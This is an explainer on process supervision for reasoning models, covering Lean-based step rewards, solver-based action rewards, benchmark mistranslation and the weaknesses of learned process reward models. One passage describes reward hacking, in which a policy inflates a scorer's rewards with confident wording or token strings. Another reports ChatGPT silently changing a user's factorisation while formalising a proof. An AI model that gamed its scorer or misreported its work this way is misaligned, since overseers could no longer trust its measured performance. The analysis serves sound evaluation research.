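# Process supervision where no exact verifier exists

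## What an exact verifier provides at each step

Process supervision trains and checks AI models by judging each step of a written solution, whereas outcome supervision judges only the final result. Large language models solve hard problems by writing out long chains of intermediate reasoning. A chain can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, or it can be correct for thirty lines and fail in the thirty-first. Outcome supervision gives full credit to the first chain and none to the second, despite its thirty correct lines.

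The policy is the model that writes the solutions. A step is any unit that gets its own judgment, such as a line, a paragraph, a command in a formal proof, or an action by a software agent. An exact verifier, also called an oracle, is a program whose verdict on a step or an answer is correct by construction. Proof checkers are the standard example, since they accept only inferences that follow fixed rules of logic.

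Most reasoning is in ordinary language, which no proof checker can read, so developers train a second model, usually a language model itself, on labelled examples to score each step. This process reward model (PRM) predicts the judgment that an exact verifier would compute. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from an outcome reward model, which estimates from any point in the text whether the final answer will be right.

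### Learning from groups of answers

Reinforcement learning changes a policy so that outputs which earned a high reward become more likely. The version that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the policy writes a group of G answers, and each answer i gets a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than the others in its group:

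$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the changes small.

Suppose the policy writes four proofs of one theorem and one of them passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The passing proof gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed proof about −0.58. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a proof gets that proof's advantage, so a good line in a failed proof is penalized as much as the bad ones. If all four proofs fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the theorem. Step-level feedback is meant to fix both problems.

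### A true conclusion from an invalid step

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to determine whether C follows from three premises (A implies B, B implies C, and A), and it does.

The checker in the example is a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to assign true or false to each letter so that a whole formula is true. It tests a step by checking whether the step's assumptions and the negation of its conclusion can all be true together. If no assignment makes them all true, the conclusion must be true whenever the assumptions are, so the step is valid.

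Step 1 of the sample solution concludes B from "A implies B" and "A". For the step to fail, A would have to be true and B false while A implies B, which is impossible, so step 1 passes. Step 2 concludes C from B and "A implies B". The solver finds a counterexample in which A and B are true and C is false. Both assumptions hold but the conclusion doesn't, so step 2 fails.

Yet C does follow from the premises, and the solution's final answer is right. The model cited the wrong premise for this step; "B implies C" would have justified it. Outcome supervision would reward the whole solution, and a hurried human grader might also accept the step because they already believe its conclusion. The solver tests only whether the stated assumptions imply the stated conclusion. The method must also check that each step uses only the premises and earlier results, since otherwise a step could assume anything.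 Kamoi and colleagues use verdicts of this kind as training labels for PRMs.

### Lean as a source of step rewards

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people state theorems and prove them with commands called tactics. Each tactic replaces the current goal with simpler ones, and the proof is finished when no goals remain. Lean first elaborates the tactics, working out what each one refers to and whether it fits the goal. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof.

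Many research groups reward a policy when Lean accepts a whole proof. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, also use what Lean records along the way. The policy writes a complete proof, and Lean parses it into a syntax tree. Kim and Yun extract the tactics from the tree and sort them by position in the text, so that they follow the order in which the policy wrote them. A tactic that does not appear in Lean's error log counts as locally sound. Each tactic then gets one of three rewards:

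- 1, if the whole proof passes;
- −0.05, if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error;
- −0.1, if the tactic contains the first error or comes anywhere after it.

The last rule, first-error propagation, treats every tactic after the first error as wrong too, even though Lean may find no error in it. The policy writes from left to right, so everything after the error depends on an invalid beginning. When Kim and Yun dropped the rule for one of their models, that model's scores fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

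To combine the two kinds of feedback, the method subtracts the group's average outcome reward from the tactic's reward and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token is usually the start of the tactic's name, such as "intro" or "apply", so it marks where the policy commits to a way forward.

In the group of four proofs above, each tactic in the passing proof gets an extra 0.75 on top of 1.73. In the failed proofs, a sound tactic gets an extra −0.30 on top of −0.58, and a tactic at or after the error gets an extra −0.35. The policy therefore still learns to avoid the sound steps of a failed proof, only slightly less strongly than the unsound ones. Lean's step verdicts change the extra term by only 0.05, while the gap between a sound step in a failed proof and any step in a successful one is 1.05. When all four proofs fail, GRPO alone provides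 no training signal, but the scheme still helps because the tactic terms of −0.05 and −0.1 remain.

Kim and Yun tried this on two 7-billion-parameter provers, small by current standards, with 10,000 training samples and four proofs per theorem. They tested on MiniF2F, which contains competition problems, and ProofNet, which contains undergraduate exercises. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 (or 64) attempts passes Lean.

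| Prover | Test set | Attempts | Before | Outcome reward only | Outcome and tactic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 64 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 32 | 17.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 64 | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 32 | 54.9% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 64 | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
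| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 32 | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 64 | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

Seven of the eight comparisons show a gain over the starting model, from 0.6 to 2.5 points. The exception is STP-Lean on ProofNet with 64 attempts, which fell from 19.1% to 19.0%. The gain over outcome-only training is 0.4 to 1.4 points, except in that same comparison, which shows none. These gains are small. The MiniF2F test set has 244 problems, so a point is two or three of them, and several of the scores vary by half a point or more between runs. But the direction is consistent, and since Lean was already checking every proof, the step rewards required almost no extra computation.

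One of Kim and Yun's control experiments tested how much of the gain comes from the step verdicts themselves. They set both penalties to −0.1 for STP-Lean, so the reward no longer depended on where the first error fell, and Lean's judgment of individual steps had no effect on training. On MiniF2F this version scored 57.7% and 58.7% at the two budgets, about as well as the full method. On ProofNet it scored 17.6% and 18.1%, roughly a point worse than the full method. The step verdicts seem to have helped on ProofNet's undergraduate exercises, while much of the MiniF2F gain may come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic.

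Kim and Yun did not train a PRM for comparison, because no large set of labelled steps exists for Lean, so their experiment does not show how much worse a learned scorer would have done. Their percentages are useful for comparing reward schemes on small models, but they do not show what provers can do today. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the system Seed-Prover as having solved 243 of the 244 MiniF2F problems, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes the benchmark as close to saturation.

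### When finer rewards do not help

Exact information about a proof can still make a poor reward. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, trained another 7-billion-parameter prover to submit a proof to Lean, read the error message and revise. With a plain reward for success or failure, the model rose from 63.1% to 68.4% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts. They then tried adding, one at a time, three finer rewards computed from Lean's record of the proof:

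- the number of tactics, which brought the score to 69.2%;
- the average "automation level" of the tactics, on a scale that ranks powerful commands above elementary ones, which brought it to 68.0%;
- the share of open goals that a tactic closes, which brought it to 67.2%.

That is two more, one fewer and three fewer problems solved than with the plain reward. Even the one improvement is hard to interpret, because Ji and colleagues explain that fewer tactics often mean a more elegant proof, but their formula, as printed, gives a higher reward for using more tactics.

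This does not contradict Kim and Yun. Ji and colleagues added the finer rewards only to proofs that had already passed, so the rewards graded style and could not help the policy tell sound steps from faulty ones in failed attempts. Lean's counts were all correct, but the belief that powerful tactics or quickly closed goals make for better training was a human guess that no proof checker verifies.

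Their system did benefit from something else an exact verifier provides, a description of what went wrong. In one example, Lean located a type mismatch at a particular line, and the model repaired it. The trained model scored 64.7% on first drafts alone, and one round of revision raised the score to 68.4%.

### What the check leaves open

A valid step may be useless. Kim and Yun show this with a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad about functions on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and called omega, a tactic that decides linear integer arithmetic. The problem involves an unknown function and is beyond what omega can handle, so the proof failed there. The omega call received the −0.1 penalty. The nine substitutions were correct and received the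 milder −0.05, although they had not advanced the proof. Lambert makes the same point about the labels used to train PRMs, which tend to record whether a step is correct, even though a correct step may not put the solution on the right path.

An exact verifier can also accept a proof of the wrong statement. Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement was translated correctly from ordinary mathematics. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, including MiniF2F and ProofNet, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, they had a mechanical certificate of a real defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The counts include different versions of the same problem, so they are not error rates. One ProofNet exercise omitted the condition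 that a vector space is finite-dimensional. A statement in another benchmark, CombiBench, had contradictory hypotheses, so Lean accepted a trivial proof. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) also lists missing brackets and wrong quantifiers among the usual causes of mistranslation. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that translation had made some of the problems in the miniF2F benchmark easier. A prover that solves the easier version still gets full credit. If the same fault occurred in training, the verifier would reward every step of a proof of the wrong theorem.

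The software around the kernel can also cause errors. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the "apply?" tactic report success without an ordinary kernel check, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to it. Kim and Yun used version 4.9.0, as did Ji and colleagues. That version is in the affected range, but this alone does not show that the bug affected their results. Time limits can cause the opposite error. Kim and Yun counted any proof that took Lean longer than 15 seconds as a failure, so some correct proofs may have gone unrewarded. Training went worst with a 5-second limit.

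### What a learned scorer has to earn

A PRM shares most of these limits, since it can approve a useless step or misread the question. It must also acquire four properties that a proof checker has from the start.

The first thing an exact verifier provides is correct labels. Lean needs no examples of good and bad steps, whereas a PRM learns from such examples and reproduces their mistakes. Kamoi and colleagues describe the usual sources of labels as costly and noisy. ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions with the first error marked, discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because human experts disagreed about them. So before training on the labels, developers need to check them against a small set of steps judged as carefully as possible.

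An exact checker also applies the same rules to every proof, even one written in an unfamiliar style or with its independent steps reordered. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five PRM-style models on 4,687 solutions, which they altered in ways meant to leave correctness unchanged. Adding redundant restatements raised the score of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, by more than a tenth on 47.6% of the solutions. Reordering steps lowered the correlation between another model's scores and correctness from 0.381 to 0.229. Some of that drop may be justified, because human reviewers of a sample found that reordering had broken about one solution in nine, and a filter meant to remove such cases may have missed a few. The score increases from restatements are harder to justify. Evaluations therefore need to measure how a PRM's accuracy changes when the inputs stop resembling its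 training data.

Lean's verdict does not depend on persuasive wording such as "clearly", which matters because the policy that wrote the solution may benefit from convincing the scorer. Shihab and colleagues found that inserting such markers of confidence distorted PRM scores, and *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that short strings of tokens can broadly raise the rewards of invalid solutions. A policy could learn to exploit these weaknesses during training without anyone intending it. This is one route to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but performance on the real objective does not. An audit of the scorer therefore needs solutions written to fool it as well as solutions that happen to be wrong.

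Finally, an exact verifier can be used many times with little compute and no loss of reliability. Kim and Yun's training runs took less than a day on four graphics processors, with Lean checking the proofs throughout, and its last verdict was as trustworthy as its first. Because Lean is reliable, it also makes sense to count a problem as solved when one attempt in 64 passes. With a fallible scorer, each further attempt is another chance for a wrong solution to be accepted. If a scorer accepts 2% of wrong solutions, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of 64 wrong attempts about 73% of the time. An error rate per solution is therefore of little use unless someone has also measured how often the scorer accepts a wrong solution over the number of attempts it will face in use.

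## Deciding whether an exact verifier is really unavailable

A PRM brings label errors and exploitable weaknesses that a proof checker does not have, so it is worth training one only for the judgments that no program can make. A developer can find out which judgments those are by asking five questions in order:

1. Can people or AI systems write the whole task in a formal language that a proof checker reads?
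2. Can a solver or another program judge single actions?
3. Can a program check part of each step?
4. Can a program check at least the final answer?
5. Is there nothing that a program can check?

Each question applies to whatever the earlier ones leave unsettled. If an agent rebooks flights for an airline's customers, a program can check that its commands are well formed, and the booking database shows whether the passenger ended up on the right flight. No program can determine whether the agent explained the fare rules clearly, so judging that might require a learned scorer.

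### Formalising the whole task

A task's difficulty is a poor guide to whether it has an exact verifier. In November 2026, AI systems settled two long-standing problems in mathematics, and Lean checked both proofs.

One of them, VP versus VNP, concerns two functions of a square matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger matrices the two functions still differ only in their signs, but the determinant has a fast method and nobody had found one for the permanent. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, summarises Anthropic's proof that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ additions and multiplications (the Ω hides a constant), which grows faster than any polynomial in n. OpenAI released its own proof the same day, with a slightly weaker bound. Aaronson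 (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers the Lean versions a stronger guarantee than mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper.

The other problem, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, is about many-dimensional shapes with flat faces. It held that you can get from any corner to any other by following at most a polynomial number of edges, measured in terms of the dimension and the number of faces. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls leading a public collaboration on the problem in 2010. OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, had not read the proof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. According to an AI estimate that Huiberts passes on, the smallest shape in the construction has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. Nobody could build a shape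 that large and count its edges, but Lean can check the argument.

Formalising a proof can take a lot of code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson reports that the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis took 17.4 million lines of Lean. Ordinary papers need far less. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes one whose Lean version has 136 files and about 26,000 lines. Its system proved all twelve results of a second paper but only 20 of the 29 in a third, where it also showed that two minor results were false and could not be repaired. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), earlier projects of this kind relied on teams of volunteers. AI models now write much of the code, so finding people who can check that the formal definitions mean what they should may be harder than writing it.

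A mistranslated theorem statement can make a valid proof worthless, as the faults in Lean benchmarks showed. Step labels can also be wrong because the formal proof may not follow the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. A user offered a wrong proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is false, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and this product equals −1. When the user asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the resulting proof. A developer who used that acceptance to label the user's steps would train a PRM to accept the false factorisation.

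Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One written lemma controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs five. They argue only that Lean has not checked the proof as written, not that the proof is wrong. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) mentions another case, where OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper.

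Aaronson has little patience with people who dismiss a result over small deviations of this sort. That seems right if the question is whether the theorem is true, since Lean has checked a proof of it and only the formal statement is left to inspect. But a step label is a judgment about the written argument, so the objection holds for step labels.

The simplest way around it is to have the policy write in Lean from the start, as Kim and Yun's provers did, so that only the theorem statement needs translating. Where solutions must stay in ordinary language, developers can formalise them piece by piece. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) presents a method that splits a written proof into segments before translating it, though so far only for Euclidean geometry. *LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system for checking students' proofs, distinguishes faithful translations, which preserve what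 the student wrote, from accurate verdicts, which match an expert's judgment of the step. Developers need to measure both faithfulness and accuracy, because an unfaithful translation can still produce an accurate verdict by luck.

### Solvers that judge single actions

Some tasks have no proofs to check but do have a program that can work out a good next move. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, turn such programs into step verifiers. At each position the program computes a set of preferred actions, including any that are equally good. The policy's action then earns one of three rewards:

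- +1, if it is in the preferred set;
- 0, if it is legal but not in the set;
- −1, if it is illegal or unreadable.

Yuan and colleagues tried this on three puzzles. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the program searches for the shortest solutions and gives the top rank to every move that begins one. In Sudoku, it uses the known solution and gives the top rank to correct digits in cells that the rules already force or, if there are none, in the cells with the fewest options. It treats a wrong digit as illegal. In Minesweeper, it lists every arrangement of mines consistent with the visible board and calculates the chance of a mine in each cell. It gives the top rank to moves that are certain to be right or, if there are none, to the guess with the lowest risk.

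During training, the policy writes four candidate responses at each position. Each candidate's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the four, rescaled across the training batch. If one candidate is preferred and the other three are only legal, the advantages before rescaling are +0.75 for the preferred candidate and −0.25 for each of the others. One of the best-scoring candidates becomes the move, and the process repeats from the new position. GRPO would compare whole games instead of candidates at a single position.

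The policy model had 4 billion parameters. The table gives the share of puzzles solved. VinePPO, one of the comparison methods, estimates the value of each position by sampling complete continuations, called rollouts, from it.

| Puzzle | Before training | Outcome reward (GRPO) | Rollout estimates (VinePPO) | Solver's action rewards | The solver itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 28.4% | 100% |
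| Sudoku | 0% | 29.0% | 0% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 32.6% | 78.6% |

Yuan and colleagues did not match total computation across methods, and their error bars measure variation across repeated tests of each trained model, not across repeated training runs. Even so, the gaps are much larger than those from Lean's tactic rewards.

Another of their experiments is directly relevant to learned scorers. When they swapped the +1 and 0 rewards at random for a fifth of the legal Sokoban moves, the success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6%, barely above the 12.2% achieved by outcome rewards without step labels. Swapping 40% gave 16.8%, so the damage did not grow steadily with the error rate. A PRM's mistakes would not be random in this way, but the result suggests that step labels can lose most of their value well before most of them are wrong.

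The rewards are also coarser than a correctness check. In Sokoban, a harmless detour and a legal push that permanently traps a box in a corner both get 0. In Sudoku, a correct digit gets 0 if the solver would have filled a different cell first.

The method's main limit is that it needs a task that some program can already solve. If a solver can find the best Sokoban move from any position, nobody needs a language model to play Sokoban. Training is worthwhile only if the skill transfers to other tasks, or if the solver relies on information that won't be available when the model is used, such as the Sudoku solution. There is some evidence of transfer. A model trained with this method on mathematics and the three puzzles together averaged 52.8% on seven general reasoning benchmarks, compared with 51.3% when the puzzles used outcome rewards and 49.3% when it was trained on mathematics alone.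 Yuan and colleagues did not test whether training the model to imitate the solver's moves would have done as well.

They also tried replacing the solver with a stronger language model on simulated customer-service tasks. The larger policy used there solved 46.4% of unseen airline tasks, compared with 34.8% with outcome rewards, and 55.3% of unseen retail tasks, compared with 43.4%. This is useful but no longer exact verification, because the stronger model suggests some reasonable actions, and a good action that is not among its suggestions counts as a miss.

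### Checking part of a step

Often, a program can check only part of a step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) builds AI systems out of small components, each with a typed contract. The contract specifies the component's input and output types and the conditions its output must satisfy.

One component, ELABORATE, uses a language model to expand terms in a text with entries from a fixed dictionary. It might turn "cancel my BOS flight" into "cancel my BOS (Boston) flight". Free text is hard to check, but a program can easily confirm that every output keeps all the original words in order and inserts only dictionary entries. These checks cannot show whether the model chose the right terms to expand.

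Another component puts tasks in order. A language model declares which tasks depend on which, and ordinary code then sorts them. The contract requires every task to appear exactly once and every declared dependency to hold. If a refund has to wait for a cancellation but the model doesn't declare that dependency, an order that puts the refund first still passes.

Bhat accordingly distinguishes deterministic contracts, which guarantee a property, from empirical ones, which catch some bad outputs without proving that the rest are good. Of the ten components, four are fully deterministic and six combine a language model with exact checks. Mistakes in the first component are especially dangerous because it converts raw text into structured records that every later check treats as true. Its contract therefore requires all text in the records to be copied word for word from the source, although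 a sentence attributed to the wrong speaker could still go undetected.

In Bhat's tests on programming and customer-service benchmarks, systems built this way beat models trained with reinforcement learning by an average of 27.8 percentage points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contracts, and most of the advantage seems to come from the guided search for a good arrangement of components. When Bhat replaced that search with random sampling but kept the contracts, the median system fell from 65.6% to 17.5%. Bhat also ran no comparison with a PRM, so the case for contracts as a form of step supervision rests mainly on their design.

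The same approach can work for written proofs. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists algebraic rewriting, logical entailment and coverage of all cases among the parts of a proof that Lean can check. It also notes that such a check can go wrong if Lean tests a different inference from the one in the text, or if the formal statement does not express the original claim.

A sensible arrangement is to run the exact checks first, reject any step that fails, and use a PRM to score the rest. The PRM's accuracy should then be measured only on steps that pass the checks. Suppose a set contains 100 wrong steps. The exact checks catch 70 of them, and the PRM catches the same 70 plus 10 more. The PRM catches 80% of the errors in the full set, but only 10 of the 30 that the checks miss.

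### When only the final answer is checkable

Many mathematics problems have a known answer but no way to check the reasoning. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that the usual argument for buying step labels for these problems is weaker than it seems. The argument is that one verdict on a long solution gives too little information.

In their model a solution has H steps, and each action $a_h$, taken in a state $s_h$, earns a hidden reward. The learner sees only the total R. It has a set $\mathcal{D}$ of solutions sampled from an old policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$, and a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate step-reward functions. It picks the candidate whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals:

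$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \right)^2$$

The result is a step scorer learned without any step labels. Let J(π) be the true average total reward of some new policy π, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that the learned scorer predicts. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}}) \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

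where the symbol ≲ hides a constant. The coverage term C is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the old policy did. An algorithm designed for step rewards can therefore run on the learned ones and lose only an error of this size. That is the sense in which outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H. Those factors can matter in practice, since under this bound doubling the number of steps multiplies the data required by eight.

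C compares single actions rather than whole sequences. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. The old policy produced the new policy's sequence only about once in a million attempts, but it took the first option half the time at every step, so C is 2 if the state records only the step number.

The theorem assumes that the solutions are independent samples, that the true step rewards are in the class $\mathcal{R}$, and that they add up to the observed total. Jia and colleagues' guarantee of a good final policy also requires the old data to cover every policy that training might produce, although a more conservative algorithm requires coverage of only the best policy.

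Coverage is the weak point for language models, because the state of a text is everything written so far. Reaching step 20 by one particular route is therefore a one-in-a-million event, and C in the example rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that treat each token as an action. Guarantees for process supervision usually depend on the same ratio, so the comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but both guarantees are then weak.

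The theorem also doesn't provide a fast way to find the best-fitting reward function, and it takes the data as given, so it leaves out exploration. The Sudoku results show why exploration matters. The untrained model solved no puzzles, so at first it had almost no successes to learn from, while the solver could reward the model's first move. Step feedback can help a great deal in such a case without contradicting the theorem.

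If R records only whether the final answer is right, training on it doesn't teach the scorer to penalize an invalid step that still leads to the right answer. When nobody can check the outcome, there is no R to fit. A developer could substitute a language model's rating of the whole solution, but the learned step rewards would then reproduce that model's biases, and more data would not remove them.

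For tasks with checkable answers, outcome supervision is the natural baseline, and a process reward model (PRM) should have to beat it with the same resources. Known answers can also help train the PRM, since rollouts from a partial solution show how often it leads to the right answer.

### When no program can check the result

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent interactions among the tasks with no deterministic check. These tasks may have several acceptable outcomes, whose quality can depend on context or on consequences that appear much later.

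Informal proofs are a less obvious case because they could in principle have an exact verifier, but often nobody has formalised them yet. Of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, only some came with Lean proofs. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Experts are not an easy substitute for Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found one of the papers impossible to read without AI help. That paper had a Lean certificate, but for an equally difficult paper without one, step labels from experts would be slow to collect and hard to trust.

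Open-ended research is harder still, because it has no formal statement to aim for. A program can confirm that an experiment ran and that the reported numbers match the logs. These checks are useful, but they don't show whether the experiment answers the question. A reward for working code would not penalize an agent that did all the engineering correctly but tested the wrong thing.

A learned scorer is most needed in this last situation, but also hardest to audit. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. The developer needs a gold sample, which is a small set of steps that experts have labelled as carefully as possible. The developer should also stop training the policy against the scorer once new expert judgments no longer show real improvement.

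| What a program can check | Example | Recommended supervision | What still needs measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole task | Theorems in Lean | The proof checker; a learned scorer only to guide the search | Whether formal statements, and any translated steps, match the originals |
| Single actions | Sudoku, Sokoban | Rewards from the solver's preferred actions | Whether the solver overlooks good actions, and whether the skill transfers |
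| Part of each step | Tool calls, algebra in written proofs | Exact checks first, then a PRM for what remains | The PRM's errors on steps that pass the checks |
| Only the final answer | Mathematics problems with known answers | Outcome supervision, plus a PRM if it does better at equal cost | How often a right answer rests on an invalid step |
| Nothing, or only incidental details | Unformalised proofs, open-ended research | Expert judgment and a PRM audited against a gold sample | The PRM's errors on new work, especially work produced by training against it |

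## Defining the step, its label and the training objective

A proof checker applies a fixed rule to each inference. For solutions in ordinary language, the developer chooses both what counts as a step and the rule for judging it, and these choices determine what a PRM's score means. Two PRMs trained on the same solutions can score the same step differently and both be correct if one predicts whether the step is valid and the other predicts whether it will lead to the right answer.

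### Where a step begins and ends

Most developers cut solutions at line breaks. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), whose recipe many later PRMs follow, trained its solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Models without that training use line breaks inconsistently. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ProcessBench* that some solutions had line breaks in the middle of a thought, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. They deleted all the breaks, had a language model insert new ones, and dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

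Where to divide a solution into steps is still largely a matter of habit. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that there is no principled way to decide, and that a badly placed boundary can lead a PRM to penalize a valid but unfinished step. *PRPO* (2026) places boundaries at the k highest peaks in the policy's uncertainty about the next token, keeping them at least m tokens apart. This works on text without step markers, but retraining the policy can move the boundaries. The coarsest choice is to treat the whole solution as one step. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that an outcome reward model is a PRM of this kind.

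For an agent, the natural step is an action. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers agents that answer questions by looking up documents, and its steps are searches, answers and stretches of reasoning. One language model labelled the steps, and a frontier model relabelled a sample of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.82 on answers, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on reasoning steps. *PRO-Step* attributes the last figure to the labelling question, which was whether the reasoning provided "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, but judges can evidently disagree about a step's label even when its boundaries are clear.

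Reasoning models produce long working before the solution that the user reads, so developers must also choose whether to label the working, the solution or both. The solution is tidier and easier to judge, but it may leave out how the model arrived at the answer. The working includes guesses, dead ends and corrections that would count as errors in a finished solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes ReasonFlux, a system that labels the two as a pair. It rates individual steps for quality, coherence and alignment, and rates the overall strategy separately.

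### Three meanings of a label

A label can record any of three things about a step:

- its validity, meaning that it contains no mistake and follows from what came before;
- the chance of success, meaning how likely a particular policy is to reach the right final answer from here;
- its progress, meaning how much the step changed that chance.

If Q is the chance of success after a step, the progress of step h is

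$$A_h = Q_h - Q_{h-1}$$

Suppose a policy has to find the remainder when $2^{100}$ is divided by 7. The answer is 2, and the policy gets it in 30% of attempts. The table shows one attempt step by step. The success rates are invented, but a developer could measure them by sampling many rollouts after each step.

| Step | Valid? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We want the remainder of $2^{100}$ on division by 7. | Yes | 0.30 | 0.00 |
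| 2. $2^3 = 8$, which leaves remainder 1. | Yes | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| 3. 100 = 3 × 33 + 2. | No | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| 4. Wait, 3 × 33 = 99, so 100 = 3 × 33 + 1, and the answer is 2. | Yes | 1.00 | +0.45 |

The three definitions disagree about the first three steps. By validity, steps 1 and 2 are correct and step 3 is wrong. By chance of success, if a chance of at least 0.5 counts as correct, step 1 is wrong and steps 2 and 3 are correct. Step 3 is labeled correct because the policy often recovers from the slip. By progress, step 1 earns nothing, step 2 earns a large reward and step 3 earns a penalty.

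A step's label also depends on the cutoff. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to turn rollouts into labels. Soft estimation uses the share of rollouts that succeed, while hard estimation marks a step correct if any of them does. With the eight rollouts used in the paper, hard estimation would mark the false step 3 correct about 99.8% of the time. A sound step can also be marked wrong because the policy fails after it. Xie and colleagues object that a step's validity should not depend on which policy writes the continuation.

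In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) instead hold that step rewards should help a policy find right answers, which may require trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps along the way. They prefer to reward progress, the change in the chance of success that a step produces, because the chance of success itself also depends on all the earlier steps. Their example is a beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the highest scores. Step A lowers its solution's chance of success by 0.05, and step B raises its solution's chance by 0.20. If A's solution started at 0.60 and B's at 0.30, they end at 0.55 and 0.50, so a search that scores solutions by their chance of success and can keep only one keeps A's, even though step A made it worse.

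Progress also depends on which policy would finish the solution. Setlur and colleagues use a separate model for this, the prover. When the policy in training is its own prover, the step rewards add nothing to outcome rewards, because standard algorithms already compute the same quantity. A very strong prover would solve the remainder problem from any point in the table, so every step, including the false one, would show zero progress. The same happens with a very weak prover, which fails from every point. The useful provers lie in between, and some are weaker than the policy they help to improve.

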